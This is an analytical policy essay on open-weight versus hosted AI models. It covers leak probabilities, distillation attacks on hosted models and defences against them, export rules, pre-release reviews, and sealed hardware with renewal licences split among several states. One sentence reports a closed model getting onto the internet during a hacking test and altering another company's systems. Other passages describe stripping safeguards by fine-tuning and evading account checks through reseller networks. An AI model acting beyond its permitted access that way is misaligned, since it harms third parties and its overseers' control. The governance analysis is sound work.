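The widely reported figures of 3 billion Qwen downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives come from Alibaba's own statement. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared them with Hugging Face's report, which counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. Alibaba's figure may include downloads from its own site, ModelScope, which Hugging Face can't see. Fortune (2026) gives 227 million downloads for Meta. Neither Alibaba nor Hugging Face can count copies that people pass on privately.

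People also keep building on old weights when a developer releases few new ones. Meta and Google released few open models in the year before *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the field, but Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about 10 percent of the derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face.

Some models are several steps from the original. Somebody may fine-tune Qwen on medical texts, and somebody else may compress the result so that it runs on a hospital's computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads went to models with at least two such rounds of changes. A warning about a flaw in Qwen would have to reach the hospital through people who may not know one another, and the hospital might not know that its model began as Qwen.

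### A promise not to pass the weights on

In a bilateral transfer, the provider can ask the recipient to promise not to share the weights, much as arms exporters ask buyers for a certificate naming the final user. Suppose the recipient could win a favour worth 5 by giving the weights to an ally, but the provider would withhold its next model, worth 30 to the recipient, if it found out. On average, the recipient gains from sharing if the chance of discovery is below about 17 percent (5/30). The ally can run its copy on isolated machines, where the provider has little chance of noticing it.

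The provider can raise d by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the weights, so that it can trace an unauthorized copy to its source if it obtains one. The recipient may be able to obscure the differences by fine-tuning the model, and it can also claim that somebody stole the file. A careful agreement would also cover derived models and state whether the recipient may let an ally use the model through the recipient's servers.

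Even recipients that mean to keep their promise may lose the weights through a leak or theft. If each of n holders has a chance p of losing them in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one holder does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that one holder keeps the weights safe for the year is 1 − p, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n holders do. Over several years, n becomes the number of holders times the number of years. Nobody has measured p, so the 2 percent in this table is an assumption.

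| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 40 | 55% | 98% |

The provider also holds the weights, so hosted access carries the risk in the first row. For 20 holders together to be as safe as one, each would need to cut its yearly risk from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Hardware that keeps the weights sealed might help them do that. If each of the 20 secretly gave a copy to one ally, there would be 40 holders, but the provider would still be using the figures for 20.

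The formula assumes that each holder's risk is independent of the others', which is unlikely to be true. If all 20 use the same software, a single flaw may expose every copy at once. Losses then cluster, and years with no loss are more common than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either every holder loses the weights or none does, the yearly risk of any loss is 2 percent however many holders there are. But a flaw that threatens everyone would probably also raise each holder's own risk above 2 percent.

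The formula can understate the risk because attackers who fail to break into one ministry can move on to the next. Good security at one holder therefore raises the risk for others. Holders also differ in how secure they are. If 19 holders each have a yearly risk of 1 percent and a twentieth has a risk of 20 percent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 34 percent. Without the twentieth, it is 17 percent, so a provider reduces the risk much more by refusing its least secure applicant than by refusing a secure one.

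### Reactor fuel and centrifuge designs

A nuclear power station uses up its fuel, so the supplier can threaten to stop deliveries, as the United States did when it sought inspections from India over the Tarapur plant. But a supplier can't take back enrichment know-how once someone has learned it. Similarly, an AI developer can cut off hosted access to a model but can't take back a copy of the weights.

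Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to produce material for nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businesspeople supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a warhead design that apparently came from China, which had helped Pakistan's weapons programme but presumably had not meant Libya to have the design.

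Investigators later found electronic copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family in the network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but it couldn't know whether other copies existed.

Weights spread more easily than this comparison suggests. A centrifuge design is useless without uranium, special metals, precise machining and years of work. Libya paid the network for years and never built a working enrichment plant. In October 2003, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which helped expose the network. Someone who copies a model's weights has a finished product, needs no scarce material and ships nothing that customs officers could intercept.

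But large models need computing power, so a government that controls chip exports has some of a fuel supplier's leverage. Its leverage is weaker because chips last for years, millions of other customers need the same ones, and users can rent them by the hour. Smaller models, like the Meta models that leaked in 2023, run on computers that people already own.

Weights also become outdated faster than centrifuge designs. Khan's network was still selling 1970s technology thirty years later, while a leaked model may fall behind the leading models within months. This rapid aging protects a provider's commercial or military lead, but it offers less protection against misuse, since a model that can help someone make a known pathogen can still do so as long as a copy exists.

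### What users can learn from a hosted model

Critics of hosted access can object that it leaks too, because customers can train another model on the answers they receive, a practice called distillation. The developer of the new model (the student) writes a large set of prompts, collects the stronger model's (the teacher's) answers and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. Stanford trained Alpaca to follow instructions this way, using answers from a closed OpenAI model without access to its weights.

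The method has since become routine. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was appealing because it meant paying for an expensive answer once and reusing it.

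Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a much larger scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a simple quota would not have stopped the developers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

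Anthropic competes with all three companies and favours tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to other companies' work. Reuters's sources similarly disagreed about how much of the progress distillation explains. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

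Distillation transfers much less than a copy of the weights does. The student learns only from the answers its developer collects, and the developer also needs a capable starting model and the computing power to train it. Reuters concludes that the process cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models and found that distillation brought the student's answers closer in meaning to the teacher's, but software could still tell them apart to some extent. The experiment used a low-cost form of fine-tuning and measured only resemblance, so it doesn't show how well a large, well-funded effort would transfer difficult skills.

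A provider can limit what distillers get in ways it couldn't after releasing the weights. If its filters block instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions never enter the student model's training data. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts that send many similar prompts, checks applicants' identities more strictly and shares warning signs with other companies. Resellers weaken these checks by spreading traffic over many accounts and opening new ones when a provider closes the old ones. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

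Providers can also make a model's outputs less useful for training other models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns a lot from those steps. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the reasoning while keeping the answers correct. Students trained on the rewritten text learned less. The researchers could also plant a signature in the text and later detect it in the student, with almost no false alarms. However, a distiller could still train on the final answers alone, and a signature provides evidence of copying but doesn't undo it.

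A model's abilities can also spread first by distillation and then through published weights. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Claude's skills reached the public when Moonshot published weights for its Kimi models, and a criminal who could never have run a distillation project can now download the result. Hosted access therefore delays the spread of a model's abilities more reliably than it prevents it. The provider still has one advantage over a supplier that has handed over its weights. If it shuts a distiller out, the distiller keeps the answers it has collected but learns nothing from the provider's next model.

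## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. That gives it a reason to set a stricter test for publishing a model than for offering it as a service.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

Economists worked out this reason in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains why. A government that leaves land wild can still build there if it later finds that nobody values the land, but once it builds, it can't get the wild land back if it finds that people valued it highly. An analyst who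 forgets that better information will arrive therefore undervalues leaving the land alone, by an amount economists call option value.

The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose that publishing the weights brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year there is an 80 percent chance that the model proves safe and brings another 10, and a 20 percent chance that it proves dangerous and causes a harm of 60. By then, everyone knows which it is.

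| Choice | This year | Next year, if safe (80%) | Next year, if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, and publish only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Host now, and stop if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18, less what recipients lose through coercion |

Publishing now is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, but waiting is worth 8, even though it gives up all of this year's benefit.

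An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at 0, because on today's odds publishing next year is worth 8 − 12 = −4 and the developer would never do it. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8. It adds nothing to the value of publishing now, because a developer that has already published can't act on what it learns. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the difference between these two gains, which here is 8. This result doesn't depend on the developer being cautious, since the example gives no extra weight to bad outcomes.

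The example also shows how much stricter the test becomes when the developer can wait. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 20 − 70p, which is positive when p is below about 29 percent. Waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so publishing now is better only when p is below about 17 percent. Between those two figures, the expected benefit of publishing now outweighs the expected harm, but the developer should still wait.

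Hosted access does better than either, unless recipients lose a lot through coercion. Publishing now beats it only if that loss exceeds 12, the chance of danger times the harm (0.2 × 60). In general, publishing beats permanent hosting when recipients would lose more through coercion than the expected harm that switching off the service would prevent. If the chance of danger were 1 percent, the threshold would be only 0.6, and even a mild fear of being cut off would justify publishing. Most small models are probably in that position.

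Besides hosting a model forever or publishing it at once, a developer can host it this year and publish it next year if it proves safe, so that recipients are exposed to coercion for only one year. Even if recipients were too afraid to use the service at all, the plan would still be worth 8, which is better than 6. Its weakness is the promise to publish, because recipients know that a provider that has come to like its leverage can always find another reason to wait.

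Moonshot did something similar over a much shorter period. It offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In between, the British and American testing agencies reported on the model's hacking skills. But eleven days is not long to learn about a model, and neither agency had the power to stop the release.

### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that a developer can find out whether a model is dangerous without publishing it. Some dangers may appear only after thousands of people have fine-tuned the model and connected it to tools its developer never thought of. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for holding back is weaker if going ahead is the way to learn.

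Suppose that tests before release catch a dangerous model with probability q and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 12q − 4, which exceeds 6 only if the tests catch more than 83 percent of dangerous models. Few testers would claim that for their current methods. Hosting for a year and then publishing if the tests find nothing is worth 6 + 12q, again minus the loss from coercion. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, this plan is worth 12 before subtracting that loss, twice as much as publishing now. With weak tests, therefore, keeping the model from everyone is worse than publishing now, but hosting it first can be better.

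A developer can also learn some of these things early by stripping the safeguards itself and training the model to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by publishing a smaller model and seeing what people do with it. Lessons from a full release come too late for that model, but the developer can apply them to the next one. This is reassuring if models improve in small steps, because the first serious harm should then be limited, but much less so if one model is far more dangerous than the last.

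Hosting is also less safe than the table suggests, because a provider may notice misuse only after the damage has begun. If a third of the harm happened before the provider acted, hosting would be worth 14 instead of 18, and a coercion loss of more than 8 would justify publishing.

Delaying a release also means giving up its benefits in the meantime. If this year's benefit were more than 12 instead of 10, publishing now would be better than waiting. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company, which Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models. Hosted access provides most of the benefits during a delay, but not to users whom the host turns away or who can't send their data to anyone else.

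The hardest assumption to defend is that the danger depends on this developer's choice. A rival may publish an equally capable model anyway, and then holding back adds little safety (the marginal-risk argument). If the chance of that is r, the harm the developer can prevent falls from 12 to 12 × (1 − r), which is 6 when r is 50 percent and 1.2 when r is 90 percent.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of this. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so Anthropic's caution may still have prevented some harm, but not much if R1 was equally useful to a weapon-maker.

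The expectation that rivals will release similar models anyway is a weaker reason to publish weights than it seems. Holding them back gives defenders time, even if the developer's lead is short. And if every developer publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true only because they all act on it.

Developers can also misjudge a model, and it takes only one mistaken release to make a dangerous model public. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe and publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If only one developer thinks a release is safe, it should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that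 it may be wrong. The curse is also a reason for developers to adopt a common rule, since otherwise the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

The harm from a release may also fade even though the copies remain. Fisher and Hanemann show that learning clearly favours holding back if going ahead makes it impossible to change course usefully later. When the damage is delayed or temporary, learning can favour either choice. A model that exploits known software flaws becomes less dangerous as companies fix them, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. The stricter test therefore matters more for biology than for most hacking.

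Economists have argued about how far the theory extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) conclude that the theory holds widely and that the two real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. Publishing a given set of weights is close to all-or-nothing, so this dispute doesn't much affect it.

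### Export rules in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to the same models through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper would be exempt. Both distinctions roughly reflect what a government can still stop.

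Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the draft in more detail in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post about the supposed "Chinese AI ban". Under the draft, China would prohibit the export of models trained on what it classes as core national data, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also restrict the export of AI agents above a certain level of performance, and prohibit their export if they mainly serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

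New open-source releases would need a licence but would get it automatically, which Yuyuan Tantian describes as close to approval on filing. A company that privately sold restricted weights to one foreign buyer could therefore face a harder procedure than one that released them to everybody, even though the private sale would leave fewer copies in circulation. If the only aim were to keep the ability to stop misuse, the open release should face the harder procedure.

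But China has other aims. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that publishing weights helps make up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. Publication lets developers abroad improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. In the terms of the example, China gains more than most countries from publishing now. It may also think the danger is small. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the company's best models in a way that would threaten China. The United States has enough, he or she said, but already has better models.

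The filing requirement at least gives officials a chance to block a release before publication. They already seem to be considering doing so for stronger models. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, has proposed that developers only have to register ordinary open models, that frontier models go through a security assessment and export controls, and that models bearing on national security generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of dangerous abilities, such as working out how to make parts of a biological weapon, and would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that has one of them.

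The consultation closed on 15 November, and the government does not appear to have issued a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters have had to register certain transfers. This has not stopped open releases. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed theirs within a week of the proposal. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, during the consultation. The government had every reason to run the system smoothly in its first weeks, so these releases are weak evidence of how it would treat a model that worried it.

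The United States made a similar distinction in January 2025. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang write that nothing has replaced it and that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

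The American exemption covered models that developers had yet to publish, as well as published ones that nobody could recall. A company could have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one trusted foreign customer, but not to put the same weights on Hugging Face. The main reason is probably legal habit, since American export law has long left published information outside its controls. That approach suits a finished model less well than a physics paper, which a reader still has to turn into something.

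### American reviews before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give national-security agencies early access to their models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

Administration officials discussed the detailed framework with AI companies on 4 August. The government would ask American companies to submit only their closed models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities for review, and would exempt their open-weight models, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions*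 (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

If the reports are right, the review leaves out open-weight models, for which its timing matters most because the weeks before publication are the last chance to repair or withdraw them.

The exemption has a reasonable defence. American open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, so a review limited to the strongest hacking models would rarely have reached them, and a small company would find a government review harder to afford than Google would. But a capability threshold would spare those companies without a separate exemption, and it would also catch an open model that reached the frontier.

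MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta as an example. During a hacking test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the testing a closed model should get just because Meta plans to publish its weights. The general point is sound, although Ramkumar's sources thought the review might not cover even Meta's closed models.

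Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, answers a common objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies to this objection that people can get round a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but it is a weaker answer because a closed model's provider can respond when they do.

MacCarthy also accepts that a serious review needs a ban on models that fail it. Critics say such a ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that it would reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would make a banned model harder to find and run, and that cooperation with China could close part of the remaining gap. A ban would work much better before publication than after it, when the government would have to rely on pressuring hosts and on limited powers of legal recall. But an American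 ban on a model published in Beijing can only come after publication.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The exemption followed a public campaign. On 23 July, American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option. The next day, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. MacCarthy attributes the decision to leave open models out of the review partly to the wider industry campaign.

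The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and protect customers from being locked into one provider. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't see. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points whose failure would affect everyone.

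The signatories want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but once an open-weight model has been released, evidence of harm comes too late to affect the copies already in use. The signatories could best reply that harm from one model can still guide decisions about the next, but this again assumes that no single release is too damaging to learn from.

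Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. He instead wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. The tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

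Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, his example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. The signatories' evidence comes mainly from software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw. Each could be right about the field they have in mind, which would be a reason to set different release rules for different model abilities.

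Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, many other signatories sell hosting, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. A testing requirement could also burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which already tests its models. But neither Amodei nor the signatories want to prohibit open weights as a category. That leaves the case where nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous. The example supports holding the weights back during testing, provided that the tests can detect the danger and have an end date. Without an end date, a testing requirement can block release indefinitely without anyone having to argue for a ban.

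### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose that developers open a model only as far as they have shown that it is safe. Most models could stay freely downloadable. For those that exceed agreed danger thresholds but would be useful to science, developers could give the weights to vetted researchers, or let people work with the model without receiving the weights.

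Their plan would require a developer to have credible evidence of safety before publishing, whereas the July signatories would ask a government for evidence of harm before it restricted anything. Özcan and colleagues stress that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models are changing so quickly. They also admit that there is no agreed standard for deciding which model belongs in which tier. Until there is one, each company sets its own thresholds, and the public can download whatever the least cautious company is willing to release.

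Releasing a model in tiers lets a developer learn from a small release before making a larger one. Each transfer of the weights to a researcher is still irrevocable, and adds another holder who might lose control of them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may never be safe to release openly, which would leave most of the world without them.

### When holding back is also hard to undo

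That outcome is the main worry about applying the stricter test to every powerful model. Bostrom weighed it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the technology, but it could also tighten the race to build very advanced AI, so that a leading developer would lose its position if it paused to make its system safe. Sharing safety methods doesn't have this drawback, and a developer can do it without sharing its weights.

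Withholding the weights is also irreversible if one project gets so far ahead that nobody can later make it share. Fisher and Hanemann's model allows for this, since the irreversible mistake in it is failing to act against pollution in time. Suppose keeping the AI model hosted carries a 5 percent chance of a lasting concentration of power, which would be a loss to the world of 300. The expected loss is 15, which is more than the 12 that hosting saves.

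Both of those figures are invented, and small changes to either would reverse the answer. The answer also depends on whether publishing would prevent the concentration. Publishing one model's weights would do little to restrain a project that kept its next model and most of the world's computing power, though it would do more if other developers could use the weights to catch up.

The example also leaves out who decides. In the land case, a public authority weighs the gains and losses for everyone. With a hosted model, the provider or its government has the power to stop service, and may use that power for its own ends. The benefit of 18 in the table is a total for the whole world. A small state might receive very little of it and suffer most of the harm from coercion, so it could accept every number in the provider's calculation and still prefer to have the weights.

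## Arrangements between hosted access and full release

Whoever can recall a model can also threaten its users with recall. Better technology can't fully separate these two powers, but it can change who holds them and on what grounds they may use them. For example, a provider that needed two other governments to agree before it disabled a ministry's copy would find it hard to threaten the ministry over a tax law, but it might still get their agreement if the model turned out to help people make pathogens.

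Under an ideal arrangement, nobody could use the supply to coerce the recipient, someone could stop dangerous copies, and the recipient couldn't pass the model on. The arrangement would have to be in place before anyone published the weights, so it is too late for a model like Kimi K3.

### Sealed copies on the recipient's premises

A sealed copy depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected region inside a processor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies two main properties of these environments. Isolation stops the machine's operating system, and therefore its administrator, from reading or altering what happens inside. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there by verifying a report that the chip signs.

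*Attestable Audits* (2025), a protocol for testing secret models, shows how a developer can deliver a model this way. The protected region generates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private one. The developer checks the chip's report, uses the public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the model, and sends the encrypted key with the encrypted model. Only the protected region can then decrypt the model and run it.

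Companies already sell closed models for use on customers' own premises. Google Cloud offers Gemini on Nvidia machines that the customer can buy, in a connected version and an air-gapped version with no link to outside networks. Its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes using protected virtual machines and Intel's attestation system to guard the weights and the customer's prompts. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) write in *One year on* that Microsoft's customers can run AI models on their own machines in "fully disconnected environments". Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks.

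If the machine needs nothing more from the provider after installation, only the recipient can stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hardened form of this arrangement that would give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model. The provider can't coerce the recipient by threatening to withdraw that version, but it can't recall or repair it either. Losing recall matters less here than after a public release, because criminals can't download the model and nobody can strip its safeguards by fine-tuning. The remaining danger is that the recipient, or people it lets use the machine, may find prompts that get round the safeguards without the provider noticing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitoring tool on the Pentagon's systems scores prompts to Claude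 for risk, but the tool can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

If the machine has to fetch the model's key from the provider after every restart, a power cut makes the recipient dependent on the provider again. The recipient can check for this before relying on the machine by disconnecting it from the network and restarting it.

A recipient that can't read the weights also has to trust how the provider trained them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. With readable weights, it could have tried to fine-tune the refusals away. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, in the Pentagon case, the government worried about restrictions inside the software "that the government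 isn't aware of". That worry remains even though Anthropic can't alter a deployed copy, because the copy may arrive with an unwelcome restriction already in it.

Neither a sealed deployment nor a copy of the weights helps a customer get the next model. This was one reason the lack of a kill switch did not reassure the appeals court, which said the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

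The seal is the weakest part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that protected hardware is not secure by design against a physical attacker, so its surroundings need a separate assessment. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat current protections, including the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products are meant to resist, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms this for Intel. That position is reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the machines, but in a sealed transfer the party that the provider is guarding against owns the building and employs the guards.

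Current seals would therefore probably stop a curious employee or an ordinary company, but a provider shouldn't count on them to stop a state's intelligence service. A state that extracts the weights even once has everything it would have received in a bilateral transfer, and can secretly pass the weights on.

Petrie and colleagues propose much stronger hardware, which would seal each AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks how the chip is used in a tamper-proof enclosure. Any attempt to open it would erase the secret keys, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. They would keep this tamper response separate from the checking processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as another kill switch. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones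 to compromise on security, and in 2025 they were still calling for the research to begin. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a related scheme that ties licensed weights to a single device, so that a copied file would be useless on any other.

### Licences that run out

A machine can be designed to stop by itself unless it receives a new licence. This works even if the machine is isolated or its owner disconnects it, when a provider couldn't send it a stop command. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences in the form of cryptographic keys that unlock a chip for a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator supplies another key. The operator can bring the key on a memory stick, so the machine never has to go online.

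The idea comes from export control, where the aim was to make smuggled chips useless. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a firmware update (a change to the software built into the chip) could bring a minimal version to existing chips within a year, if those chips had certain common security features. An owner might be able to defeat it, but would need expensive equipment and might struggle to do it reliably on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed that a central authority approve or refuse each renewal, which would let governments pause AI development. These are all still proposals.

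The issuer's leverage depends heavily on whether the licence covers the chip or only one model. If it covers the chip, the issuer can stop everything the recipient runs on it, including the open-weight models from other suppliers that the recipient could otherwise fall back on. A licence that unlocks only the sealed model leaves the recipient free to run other models on the same machines. A provider that wants to be able to recall its model, but doesn't want leverage over the recipient, should have no objection to the narrower licence.

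The length of the licence determines how much notice the recipient gets and how long the provider must wait for the model to stop working. With a three-month licence, a provider that decides to stop renewing waits six weeks on average and three months at most. If the tax authority needs six months to move to another model, the provider could guarantee that notice by issuing twelve-month licences and renewing them every six months. A recall would then take six to twelve months, and somebody could misuse the model throughout that time.

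Advance notice doesn't remove the provider's leverage either. It prevents a sudden outage, but the authority still ends up with the weaker alternative and loses €50 million in the first year. If the provider alone issues the licences, this design differs from hosted access only in delaying a cutoff and giving the authority better privacy.

Another weakness of licences that count computation is that a recipient that expects to be refused more computation can save its remaining allowance for the work it cares about most. This helps a hospital, but a group that wants help with one pathogen may need very little computation and could save it for a year. To limit that danger, the licence also needs an expiry date, and the sealed machine needs a clock that its owner can't set back.

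### Five key-holders, three needed

Several states can jointly hold the power to renew. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have known how to split a key s so that any three of five holders can use it together. In one method, a and b are chosen at random and each holder gets one point on the curve y = s + ax + bx². Three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two points are compatible with every possible value of s.

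The key should sign renewals rather than unlock the weights, since any three holders could otherwise take the model for themselves. In practice, the states would use a version of the method in which each signs separately, so nobody ever assembles the whole key.

Suppose the five holders are the provider's state, its ally, the recipient, the recipient's partner and a neutral state, and that the sealed model keeps running as long as three of them sign. It stops only if three refuse. Of the ten possible groups of three, six include the recipient, which won't vote to cut itself off, so four groups could coerce it. If the recipient's partner is loyal, the only group left is the provider's state, its ally and the neutral state.

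Now suppose the recipient really is misusing the model. It and its loyal partner sign for renewal, but they can block the recall only if the neutral state joins them. The neutral state therefore decides both cases. The machine checks only the number of signatures, not the reasons for them, so the design works only if the neutral state tells a trade dispute from a real danger and votes accordingly.

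Changing the number of votes required doesn't solve this. If stopping the model takes k refusals, then 6 − k signatures are enough to keep it running, so each extra refusal required makes both coercion and recall harder. The table shows how much harder, assuming the provider's state always refuses, the recipient always signs, and the other three decide independently. Each of those three refuses with 20 percent probability if the provider is trying to coerce the recipient, and 80 percent if the danger is real.

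| Refusals needed to stop the model | Signatures that can block a recall | Chance that coercion succeeds | Chance that a justified recall succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern is encouraging because requiring three refusals makes coercion unlikely while still allowing most justified recalls. The improvement comes entirely from the other states' independence, so the choice of holders matters more than the cryptography. If one of the three always votes with the provider's state, the chance of successful coercion rises from 10 to 36 percent. If all three do, the recipient is no better protected than before, and may be worse off, because a cut-off would now look like the judgement of the international community.

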